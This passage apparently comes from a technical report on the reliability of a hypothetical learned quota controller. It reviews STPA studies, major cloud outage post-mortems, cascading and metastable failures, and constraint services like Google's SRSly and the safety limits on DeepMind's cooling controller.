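Google's most detailed figures come from the Maps design. Engineers found three gaps in a first 90-minute session. Theo Klein says on Google Prodcast that five engineers spent about 27 hours in total finding and fixing seven design flaws, or roughly four hours per flaw. The fixes only required rewriting the design document. The design had already passed its normal review and was ready to ship. For some of Google's most complex systems, Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis took engineer-weeks, and they report hundreds of scenarios found across those systems.

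These figures come from people who promote or teach STPA at Google, and they do not show how many flaws the analyses missed. Thomas and colleagues estimate that finding the Maps flaws later would have cost weeks or months, but that is a judgement about something that did not happen. They also report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage, which is good evidence that the method finds real problems, although in those cases nobody fixed them in time.

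Google departs from MIT's approach in two ways that matter for a quota controller. Its engineers rarely finish an analysis, because they find so much in the first 20%. For Maps, they examined 20% of the control structure. They also don't try to fix every scenario. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and how much prevention would cost. It avoids probabilities, which are hard to estimate without many samples, so this kind of analysis can't supply the outage frequency that the break-even calculation needs. The ranking could also give a low priority to a disaster that can happen in only one way and is expensive to prevent. It seems unwise to stop at 20%, or to drop a scenario on cost alone, when the controller can write to 50,000 machines.

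Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent studies support this only in part.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. With STPA, the groups found on average 44% of all the software safety requirements found with any method, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for FTA. STPA was also the slowest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88, but the groups found slightly more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA. The experiment produced only three group results per method, all from people with little experience of safety analysis. The percentages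 are shares of the requirements the students found, so they don't account for any that every group missed.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's automatic collision-avoidance braking system. Of the 30 distinct hazards identified, STPA found 22 and FMEA found 21. Eight were found only by FMEA, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. However, STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals between parts.

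Both studies examined physical machines with fixed control software, so they are only indirect evidence about a learned controller in a data centre. They do suggest using the two methods together. For the quota controller, analysts could use STPA for the whole system and then go through the usage collectors part by part with FMEA, because a single faulty collector could distort many of the 2,000 quotas.

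A thorough analysis can also produce more requirements than a team can handle. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that analysing a complex system, such as a helicopter operation, can produce up to a few thousand. It finds that engineers lack frameworks for managing and ranking them, which is a particular problem when development is fast. Because each requirement traces back to a loss, a team can at least start with those that protect against the worst losses.

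Learning the method also takes time. Google's first three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus reports that most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Choosing the right level of detail for the control structure proved especially hard to teach. A company new to STPA should therefore budget for an experienced facilitator. If it cannot get one, its engineers can still draw the control structure and check the feedback to each controller, including the human ones. Google's teams frequently found missing or inadequate feedback at that stage, before they had listed any unsafe actions.

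## How one wrong setting becomes a large outage

After a serious outage, many operators publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and how they repaired it. These accounts show four ways a small error can become a large outage. A system may send the same error everywhere, an action may apply to far more than intended, automated processes may undo each other's work, or the surviving machines may be unable to carry the load of those that failed.

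### The same error everywhere at once

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and blocks attacks on them. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request on which it bases the estimate. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network so that it could react quickly when bots changed their methods.

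On 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the access permissions on that database. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began returning extra rows, which filled the file with duplicates. The software on each machine could hold at most 200 features. About 60 had been in use, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors.

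The engineers had changed the permissions gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. The gradual rollout gave no protection, because any file from a changed part went to the whole network within minutes. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part had run the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, but a correct file did not go out until 14:30.

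The invented quota controller would have the same weakness if it published its 2,000 quotas as one table for all ten clusters. Even if the company released each new version of the model to one cluster at a time, a corrupt usage figure would still reach every cluster at the next hourly run. Staged releases protect only against errors in what passes through the stages, and Cloudflare's data did not pass through them.

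### An action that matches too much

Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks in blocks called prefixes. If Cloudflare withdraws a prefix, other networks lose their route to that customer's services. Engineers used to remove unwanted prefixes by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky and set out to automate it as part of a programme to make its network more reliable.

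The new cleanup task regularly requested a list of prefixes awaiting deletion. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task sent the filter "pending_delete" without a value. The system that received the request ignored the empty filter and returned every customer's prefixes, and the task began deleting them all.

The task began withdrawing prefixes at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. In those 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. A much faster task would have withdrawn the other 75% before engineers could stop it.

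Repairing the damage took longer than causing it. Many customers could announce their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to restore those settings on every machine in the network and finished at 23:03, more than four hours after they had stopped the task.

Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a task that changes customers' data without a customer's request. The blog post *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident, though that doesn't make the manual process safe. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017) describes an engineer who followed an established procedure to remove a few servers, but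 mistyped one input and removed a larger set. Google's automation once erased machines across its content-delivery network through a mistake much like Cloudflare's.

A quota controller could make this error without any bug in its own code. Suppose it cuts the quota of every service that used less than half of its allowance, which is normally about 100 of 2,000 services. If the usage feed wrongly reports zero for every service, the controller will cut all 2,000 quotas. A check on individual cuts could pass them all, because each may look reasonable given the reported usage. The total would look wrong to anyone who knew the usual number.

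### Automated processes that conflict

Many services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, depend on its DynamoDB database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS updates those addresses automatically as it adds and removes equipment. On 19 October 2025, this automation deleted all the addresses for DynamoDB in one region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025).

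A program named the Planner regularly drew up a new plan, a list of the equipment that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. Two of them then conflicted:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
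2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one that the first had just put into effect.

This emptied the address record and left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Checking for newer plans, running spare copies and deleting old plans are sensible precautions, but their interaction caused the outage.

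The hypothetical controller could overwrite good settings in the same way. Suppose it takes its readings at 10:00 and writes the new quotas slowly. At 10:05, an on-call engineer notices that a service is short of processor time and raises its quota. At 10:10, the controller reaches that service and replaces the engineer's value with one based on the 10:00 reading.

In August 2016, Reddit's engineers planned to move ZooKeeper, a program that recorded which servers were healthy, to new infrastructure. Reddit's autoscaler relied on ZooKeeper, so they first switched the autoscaler off. A package manager, which keeps software in its specified configuration, detected the manual change and switched the autoscaler back on, as *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* recounts from Reddit's post-mortem. The autoscaler then read the half-moved data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds.

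Reddit was down for about an hour and a half. The Register (2016) reported that the servers were not running normally until three hours after the outage began, because the caches, which store recent results to save work, were empty. Reddit's engineers had foreseen the danger and taken the right precaution. A reviewer of the quota controller should therefore ask which other programs could turn it back on after an engineer turns it off.

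### Load that overwhelms the remaining machines

In a cascading failure, the work of failed machines moves to the others, and the extra load makes those fail as well. Whether a cascade starts depends largely on how busy the machines were beforehand. If *n* equal clusters share the work evenly and *k* of them fail, then:

load on each remaining cluster = original load × n ÷ (n − k)

For the invented fleet of ten clusters, this gives:

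| Original load | One lost | Two lost | Three lost | Four lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 81% | 93% | 108% |
| 75% | 83% | 94% | 107% | 125% |
| 85% | 94% | 106% | 121% | 142% |

A fleet of ten clusters running at 65% of capacity can lose three. At 85%, it can lose only one, because a second loss puts the remaining eight at 106%. If one of those fails from the overload, the other seven run at 121%, and the next failure raises that to 142%.

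These figures are somewhat optimistic, because services slow down before they reach 100% load. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and wait for a single server, the average response time is the processing time divided by (1 − load). A request takes about 2.9 times its processing time at 65% load and 14 times at 93%. Large pools of servers slow down less than a single server at the same load, but they also slow down sharply near their limit, and callers may give up waiting before any machine is full.

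On 12 November 2026, a cascading failure hit the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to these gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, but a hidden Windows defect made the servers stop responding under the increased load. Their traffic then moved to other servers with the same defect.

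Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes figures from the preliminary report. Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service before the outage, which put about 16% more load on each remaining server. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. With total traffic unchanged, each server still running would have received more than five times its normal share. Gaps between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, while the final one attributes it to planned maintenance.

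Before the outage, the gateway had "sufficient capacity headroom", according to the preliminary report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). But Microsoft had tested the July update mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe, so the real limit was lower than it appeared in testing. In the invented fleet, if a similar defect made servers fail at 80% load instead of 100%, ten clusters at 65% could lose only one cluster, not three, without overloading the rest.

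### Failures that outlast their cause

Restarting Microsoft's servers didn't help at first. Constantin (2026) writes in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back, and that the company had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Engineers could not simply undo the update, because it was months old. They took roughly 15 hours to write and install a replacement, according to Slashdot.

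An outage can continue after its original cause is gone. A program that gets no answer usually tries again, which is useful when one request in a thousand fails. But if every request fails and programs try each one three times, a fleet that was running at 85% of capacity faces a load of 255%. Even after engineers repair the original fault, the fleet can't handle that load, so requests keep failing and programs keep retrying them.

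The fleet can recover only if the tripled load fits within its capacity, so the original load must be below about 33% of capacity. A fleet at 85% would have to turn away about 61% of its users' requests before the rest could succeed. Retries can also multiply when a request passes through several programs. If three programs in turn each try three times, the service at the end of the chain can receive 27 attempts for one user click.

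Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, coined the term metastable failure for an outage that continues after its trigger has gone. A temporary disturbance moves the system from normal operation into overload, and either state can last. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program briefly reduces its capacity to 600. Requests fail, each sender tries again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the retries keep the service overloaded.

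Such a service can run at a load of 700 for months, but after a failure it could not recover by itself unless the original load fell below 500. Measurements from ordinary days do not show the lower limit.

The calculations assume that every attempt fails during the overload, which can happen when servers spend their time on requests whose senders have already given up. If the servers instead answered as many requests as they could and rejected the rest with almost no work, fewer senders would try again in each round, and the load would fall from 255% to about 168%, 133%, 112% and 95% before returning to 85%. An operator whose servers can do this can therefore recover without keeping two-thirds of its machines idle.

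The DynamoDB outage led to a metastable failure in another AWS service, EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2 uses a manager program that regularly checks each physical server and holds a lease on it. The lease is a temporary record that expires unless the manager renews it. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., the manager had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

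AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14, engineers limited new work and began restarting the manager's machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were in place. The address fault had lasted about two and a half hours, but EC2 did not recover fully until 1:50 in the afternoon, more than eleven hours after the fault was repaired.

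EC2's recovery also left a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines. The backlog disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Their checking system brought new virtual machines into service before the settings had arrived, so health checks failed even where the equipment was working. The system repeatedly removed that equipment after a failed check and restored it when the next one succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered a safeguard that removed healthy capacity. At 9:36, engineers turned the safeguard off to bring that capacity back.

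Huang and colleagues identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. They attribute 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade (27%) to this pattern. That percentage is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and companies choose which outages to describe publicly, but the cases do show that these failures recur at large operators.

Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Tanglao's *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2022), trace many such failures to features that improve efficiency or reliability. Retries are one example. Brooker (2021) recommends their work but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others have long known about such problems. A company may therefore be able to borrow methods from those fields. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues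 combine queueing models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

### How a saving removes the margin

Raising the load from 65% to 85% lets a fleet do 31% more work. Alternatively, the fleet could do the same work on 7.65 clusters instead of ten, which would free almost 12,000 of the invented fleet's 50,000 machines. A controller rewarded for efficiency gets a higher score with each increase in load. The quota controller contributes to these increases by lowering quotas, and the company then gives the freed capacity to other jobs.

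A score based on ordinary days does not reflect the lost margin, as the hazard analysis found for quotas. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the ten clusters is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. At 85% load, the fleet is overloaded when two or more clusters are out together, which would happen for about 37 hours a year. At 65%, it is overloaded only when four or more are out, which would happen for about one minute a year. Real clusters share software, networks and controllers, so they sometimes fail together and the one-minute figure is far too low.

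Free machines are not enough to preserve the margin. Each service also needs a quota large enough to let it use them. The 11% addition in the hazard analysis covered the loss of one cluster. In general:

lowest safe quota = normal peak × n ÷ (n − k)

Surviving the loss of two clusters out of ten requires 25% above the normal peak, and surviving the loss of three requires 43%.

Running at 65% makes a cascade less likely but does not guarantee recovery. If all requests fail and programs try each one three times, the load still reaches 195%. The company would have to limit retries or reduce the computing work needed to reject a request, whatever target it chose for efficiency.

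The quota controller could also prolong an outage. When a cluster fails, the services running on it stop using its processor time. If the controller treats this as a lack of demand, it cuts their quotas, and the services are short of processor time when engineers repair the cluster and traffic returns. Retries raise measured use in the clusters still working, and the controller may move capacity to services that are mostly processing requests nobody is waiting for.

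### The outages of November 2026

In the week to 16 November 2026, people in the United States lost access to email, bank accounts and flights in quick succession. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of faults, received nearly 6 million US reports, its highest weekly total in a year (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). The outages affected an unusually large number of people, but the monthly count gives no sign that large systems had begun to fail more often. There were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

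Some officials and executives blamed security patches, the software updates that fix flaws attackers could exploit. AI models now find these flaws much faster than before, and companies are hurrying to fix them. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly installed patches to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Bank of America's chief executive also blamed AI-related security patching, as Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports. Other organisations gave different causes:

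| Organisation | Cause given | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hidden defect, heavy traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which halted flights nationwide | A flood of network traffic that destabilised older equipment | The FAA | Walker |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks | The bank | Walker |
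| United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem | The airline | Walker |
| Bank of America | Real-time security patching related to AI | Its chief executive | Betz |
| NSA internal communications | Badly installed patches for flaws that AI had found | Senator Warner's spokesperson | Forlini |

The evidence for the patching explanation is uneven. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress this explanation, but Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) rated the claim misleading. The *Sun*'s report relied on three anonymous sources, and official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Bank of America's chief executive spoke publicly six days later, so the explanation now has a named source for at least one bank. The evidence for the NSA is second-hand, and neither Microsoft nor the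 FAA has attributed its own outage to patching. JPMorgan's bug could have come from a patch, but the bank did not say so in its reported statement.

The explanation is plausible because patching has become such a large job. Forlini writes that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who told the *Washington Sun* that organisations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for". Suppose that one patch in 1,000 breaks something. A team that goes from installing 100 patches a month to 1,000 would go from about one breakage every ten months to about one a month, even if it tested each patch just as carefully. If it had less time for testing, the rate would be higher still.

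Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures, which have happened for decades, and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Her account closely fits Microsoft's. The two explanations are compatible, since a faulty patch can start a failure that then spreads by overloading the remaining machines.

### Learned controllers in the public record

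None of these outages is known to have begun with a learned controller choosing a bad setting. Cloudflare's 2025 outage comes closest, but it happened because the software failed while loading a model's input file, not because of the model's output. The cleanup task, the AWS address system and Reddit's autoscaler were ordinary automation, and Google's quota rightsizer worked as designed but received a wrong usage figure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Reports link one AWS outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, but that case concerns an agent issuing commands rather than a controller choosing settings.

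Detailed public accounts of a learned controller causing an outage appear to be rare. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few learned systems for managing services had reached production with noticeable impact by 2026. Autopilot, one of the exceptions, operates inside a company that publishes only some of its incidents. Operators mostly write post-mortems about failures that customers notice, so a controller that gave hundreds of services slightly too few resources for months might never appear in one. When operators do blame "automation" for an outage, they may not mention whether it had learned its rule.

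The cases are still relevant to a learned quota controller because shared data, broad permissions, conflicting programs and thin margins would spread its mistakes in the same ways. They are less useful for predicting how often it would make mistakes, or how it would respond during a cascade, when its readings may be unlike anything in its training data.

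## Limiting what the controller may change

Engineers cannot predict every response of a learned controller, but they can limit in advance how far and how fast it can change a setting, and have separate software enforce those limits on every action. Such limits predate learned control of data centres. Google built them to contain mistakes by its own engineers and their scripts.

### Two accidents at Google

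In their 2018 talk *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman describe two of those mistakes. In the first, an engineer wanted to erase the disks of one rack in Google's content-delivery network, which keeps copies of popular content close to users. A bug in the query that selected the machines sent every machine in the network to be erased. Users' queries slowed down, Google's internal network became congested, and engineers spent two days cleaning up by hand. In retelling Google's account, the programming podcast Coding Blocks adds that the process had run a second time, found no machines left to erase, and treated the empty list as a list of every machine.

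The second accident involved the switches that Google then used as load balancers for all traffic entering its data centres. Engineers used a script to find retired switches and send them to be decommissioned. When the data behind the script changed, the script began to identify every load balancer as retired. Luckily, the decommissioning order never took effect on the switches themselves, so they kept carrying traffic.

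A query bug caused one accident and a change in data caused the other, but in both cases an action reached far more machines than anyone intended, and no program checked the number of machines against a sensible maximum. Perot and Schulman concluded that it is easier to put safeguards around automation than to fix everything that uses automation.

### A service that must approve each action

Google's safeguard is SRSly, a constraint service it has run since 2009. A constraint service is a separate program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and can block it. To make a change, a program sends SRSly a request with an entity, meaning what the action will affect, and an intent, meaning what it will do. For example, the entity might be a rack and the intent might be to erase its disks. SRSly gathers current data, evaluates the rules that apply, and approves the action only if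 every rule allows it. It returns its decision with a reason.

SRSly also records each approval, so later requests count against the same limits. Without that record, two programs could each get approval for the last change the limits allow. Twitter built a similar service after incidents in which one engineer removed a machine from a cluster without knowing that a colleague was already removing another.

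Perot and Schulman give five patterns for rules, each with an example. The last column applies these patterns to the hypothetical quota controller, with invented thresholds.

| Pattern | Google's example | Possible rule for quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decommission at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour | Cut a quota by at most 5% a day |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines rebooting at once | Have new cuts under observation in only one cluster at once |
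| Sanity or policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | Make no cut if the usage reading is zero or missing |
| Service health check | Do nothing that affects Web Search if its on-call engineer was recently paged | Make no cut to a service with an open incident |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading rack switches if recent upgrades broke some | Stop all cuts if three recently cut services miss their SLOs |

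Under the first rule, the faulty script would have taken 100 hours to decommission all of a data centre's load balancers, giving engineers about four days to notice.

A rate limit caps how many actions can start in a given period, while a concurrency limit caps how many can be unfinished at once. The difference matters when actions get stuck. Suppose a controller may reboot 1% of machines an hour and none of them come back online. The rate limit alone would let it take down 24% in a day, but a concurrency limit of 5% would stop it after five hours.

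These rules work only if the controller cannot bypass them. In Perot and Schulman's design, SRSly issues a certificate for an approved action, so the system that carries out the action can check that it was approved. *CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, describes a stricter arrangement for the networks inside Google's clusters. Only a small group of regulating programs can reach the interfaces that change the network, and all other programs must send their requests through these programs. Under this arrangement, the quota controller would have no permission to write quotas and would instead propose them to the constraint service, which would pass approved proposals to the quota system.

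Engineers sometimes need to suspend a rule, for example to install an urgent security fix faster than usual or to prevent disruption during a demonstration. An override in SRSly can force an answer, disable a rule or change its thresholds, and engineers can restrict it to particular entities and intents. Every override has a maximum duration and expires automatically, so a temporary exception cannot become permanent.

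A mistake in the constraint service's configuration could make it block or approve every action. Google runs regression tests to confirm that the service still applies the right rules to each kind of request, and the service checks its own state for obvious errors. Google also has a "Big Red Button" for emergencies. It divides the service into separate parts and introduces changes to them slowly. If the invented fleet had one copy of the service per cluster, a bad rule would at first affect 5,000 machines.

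### Google's cooling controller, 2016 to 2018

Rules of this kind suit actions that a program can count, such as reboots. Cooling requires limits on continuous settings. The best-known example dates from July 2016, when Google (2016) announced that machine learning from DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system then only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues, who built a different cooling controller at Google, later criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

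Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that Google then put in direct control at several data centres. Every five minutes it went through the same cycle:

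1. A program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program chose the actions with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.
4. The data centre's own control system checked those actions against a second set of constraints and then applied them.

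Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the model is not confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against operators' limits in the cloud and again against local limits on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the physical equipment in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for any breach of the safety constraints |
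| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes to the equipment during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the cooling by conventional rules when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule any AI action or leave AI control at any time |

Two-layer verification is the only safeguard that can automatically stop a bad setting before it takes effect without relying on the model's own judgement. Uncertainty estimation also acts beforehand, but a model can be confident and wrong. Most of the other safeguards detect a problem or limit its consequences. Two-layer verification is effective only if the limits in each layer come from different sources. If engineers copied both sets of limits from the same faulty document, both checks would pass the same bad setting.

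Even a correct check cannot guarantee everything that operators care about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* separates limits on actions from limits on future sensor readings. A program can guarantee that it will never set the water supply above a chosen temperature, because it controls that setting. It can only predict whether the servers will stay cool enough, since that also depends on the weather and the load. Likewise, a constraint service can guarantee that no quota falls by more than 5% a day, but not that every service will have enough resources.

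Google confined the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not say how much the narrower range reduced the savings. Comparing the 2016 figure with later ones can't show this, because "up to 40%" is a maximum and the later figures are averages.

The controller reduced the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute this improvement to extra training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over a similar period. But they compared the sites with their own past performance rather than with similar sites that operators ran without AI, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

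One operator was surprised that the controller learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed inside the data centre. A minimum water temperature based on past practice would have prevented that saving. Operators therefore have to base limits on what the equipment can safely tolerate, which takes more work than copying the range of past settings.

### What operators run now

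Google's public statements do not make clear whether this controller still runs. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on the subject, reports that the company's data centres used 9% more energy in 2025 than their computing equipment alone, but does not mention learned cooling control. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats the 2016 announcement as the industry's best-known benchmark. It warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

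Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has extended its learned control from the pilot to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. It does not report savings for the wider fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead.

Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, uses a learned controller to set air temperature and humidity at several sites. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) explains that every recommendation passes through a gateway that blocks any setting outside the safe range. Equinix credits the controller with saving 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt and is considering a wider rollout.

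The gateway also reports each rejection to the model, so that it learns to avoid similar recommendations. This should reduce wasted attempts, but the model could also learn exactly where the limit is. If energy use keeps falling as the temperature rises, the model can save the most energy by staying just below the maximum. The limit should therefore leave room for sensor errors and sudden rises in temperature.

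A gateway may prevent more unsafe settings than penalties in the model's score, although penalties would be simpler. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reports on a system that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected after the model chose them. This combination led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the score did, and it still saved substantial power. Part of the benefit may have come from the imitation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

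Some suppliers leave learning out of urgent decisions. NVIDIA (2026) sells software that responds to coolant leaks in its AI systems by following policies that operators configure in advance. The response depends on where the leak is and how many devices it affects, and templates cover anything from one device to a whole building. The software may have to stop jobs, cut power and close valves quickly, and operators can read beforehand what it will do.

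According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), deep reinforcement learning is still at an early stage in production-scale data centres. But constraint services are now used for more than machine maintenance, and Google now puts a similar check between its AI agents and production.

### A limit of 5% a day

Suppose a service in the invented fleet needs 100 processor cores at its daily peak and has a quota of 130, so it has 30% to spare. The usage feed develops a fault and reports far too little use. The controller now wants to cut the quota drastically, but a rule allows a cut of at most 5% a day:

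| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota in cores | 130 | 123.5 | 117.3 | 111.5 | 105.9 | 100.6 | 95.6 |

The service runs short on the sixth day. The rule delays the outage, which helps only if someone learns of the problem within five days and can stop the cuts. In Google's 2021 rightsizer outage, nobody received that warning.

The true deadline is earlier because the quota needs an 11% margin for losing a cluster, which makes the lowest safe quota just over 111 cores. The quota falls below that level on the fourth day, although users will notice nothing unless a cluster fails. If an email is sent on Friday evening and read on Monday morning, most of the three days available could be gone.

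The rule must also specify how often the limit applies and which quota the percentage refers to. The controller runs every hour, so a limit of 5% per decision would allow 24 cuts of 5% a day. At that rate, the service would run short in the sixth hour, and its quota would be about 38 cores after a day. If the rule instead allowed a daily cut of 5% of the original quota, rather than the current one, the shortage would come on the fifth day.

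A minimum allocation would protect the service even if nobody read the notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that software that allocates computing resources should reduce a service's resources gradually, and never below a configured minimum. In this example, the minimum could be 112 cores. Engineers would have to base it on something other than the faulty usage feed, such as a load test or a figure from the service's owner, because a minimum that the controller recalculates from that feed would fall along with the quota.

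The company also needs to limit how many services' quotas one run can cut, because a faulty feed can lead to 2,000 cuts that each obey the rule. If a normal hourly run cuts about 100 quotas, the company could allow at most 150. When a run proposes more, the constraint service should reject all of its cuts and alert an engineer. If the service let through the first 150 each hour instead, the cuts would reach every service by the fourteenth run.

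The 5% limit should apply only to cuts. If the example service's demand doubled to 200 cores in an hour, the same limit on increases would leave it short of cores until the ninth day. Increases should instead require that the cluster has enough free capacity for them.

### How well limits work, and how they fail

The best evidence for central limits comes from Google's cluster networks, where at least 58% of outages since 2018 resulted from management operations such as upgrades and repairs. Liu and colleagues reviewed these outages for 2018 to 2022 and judged that their system had prevented or reduced the harm, or could have done so, in 84% of cases. Adjusted for fleet size, the number of incidents rose in 2019 to 2.36 times its 2018 level, then fell to about a quarter of the 2018 level and stayed there from 2020 to 2022. In 2022 it was 73% lower than in 2018, and the total duration of incidents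 was 82% lower.

Google introduced the system piece by piece over those years and had no comparison group. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the system because it was their main investment in reliability. A wider review at Google produced a much lower figure. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) estimated that automation, safety checks and controlled access could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered relevant. The two figures cover different kinds of outage, and people who worked on the safeguards made both judgements. Neither study tested limits on a learned controller.

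Limits that are too tight can remove the benefit of automation. The next table shows this trade-off for the quota controller. The middle column gives the day on which a service with 30% to spare runs short because of a faulty feed. The last column gives the time needed to cut a quota from twice the service's need to 30% above that need.

| Largest daily cut | First day of shortage | Days to reclaim the waste |
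|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 43 |
| 2% | 13 | 22 |
| 5% | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 |

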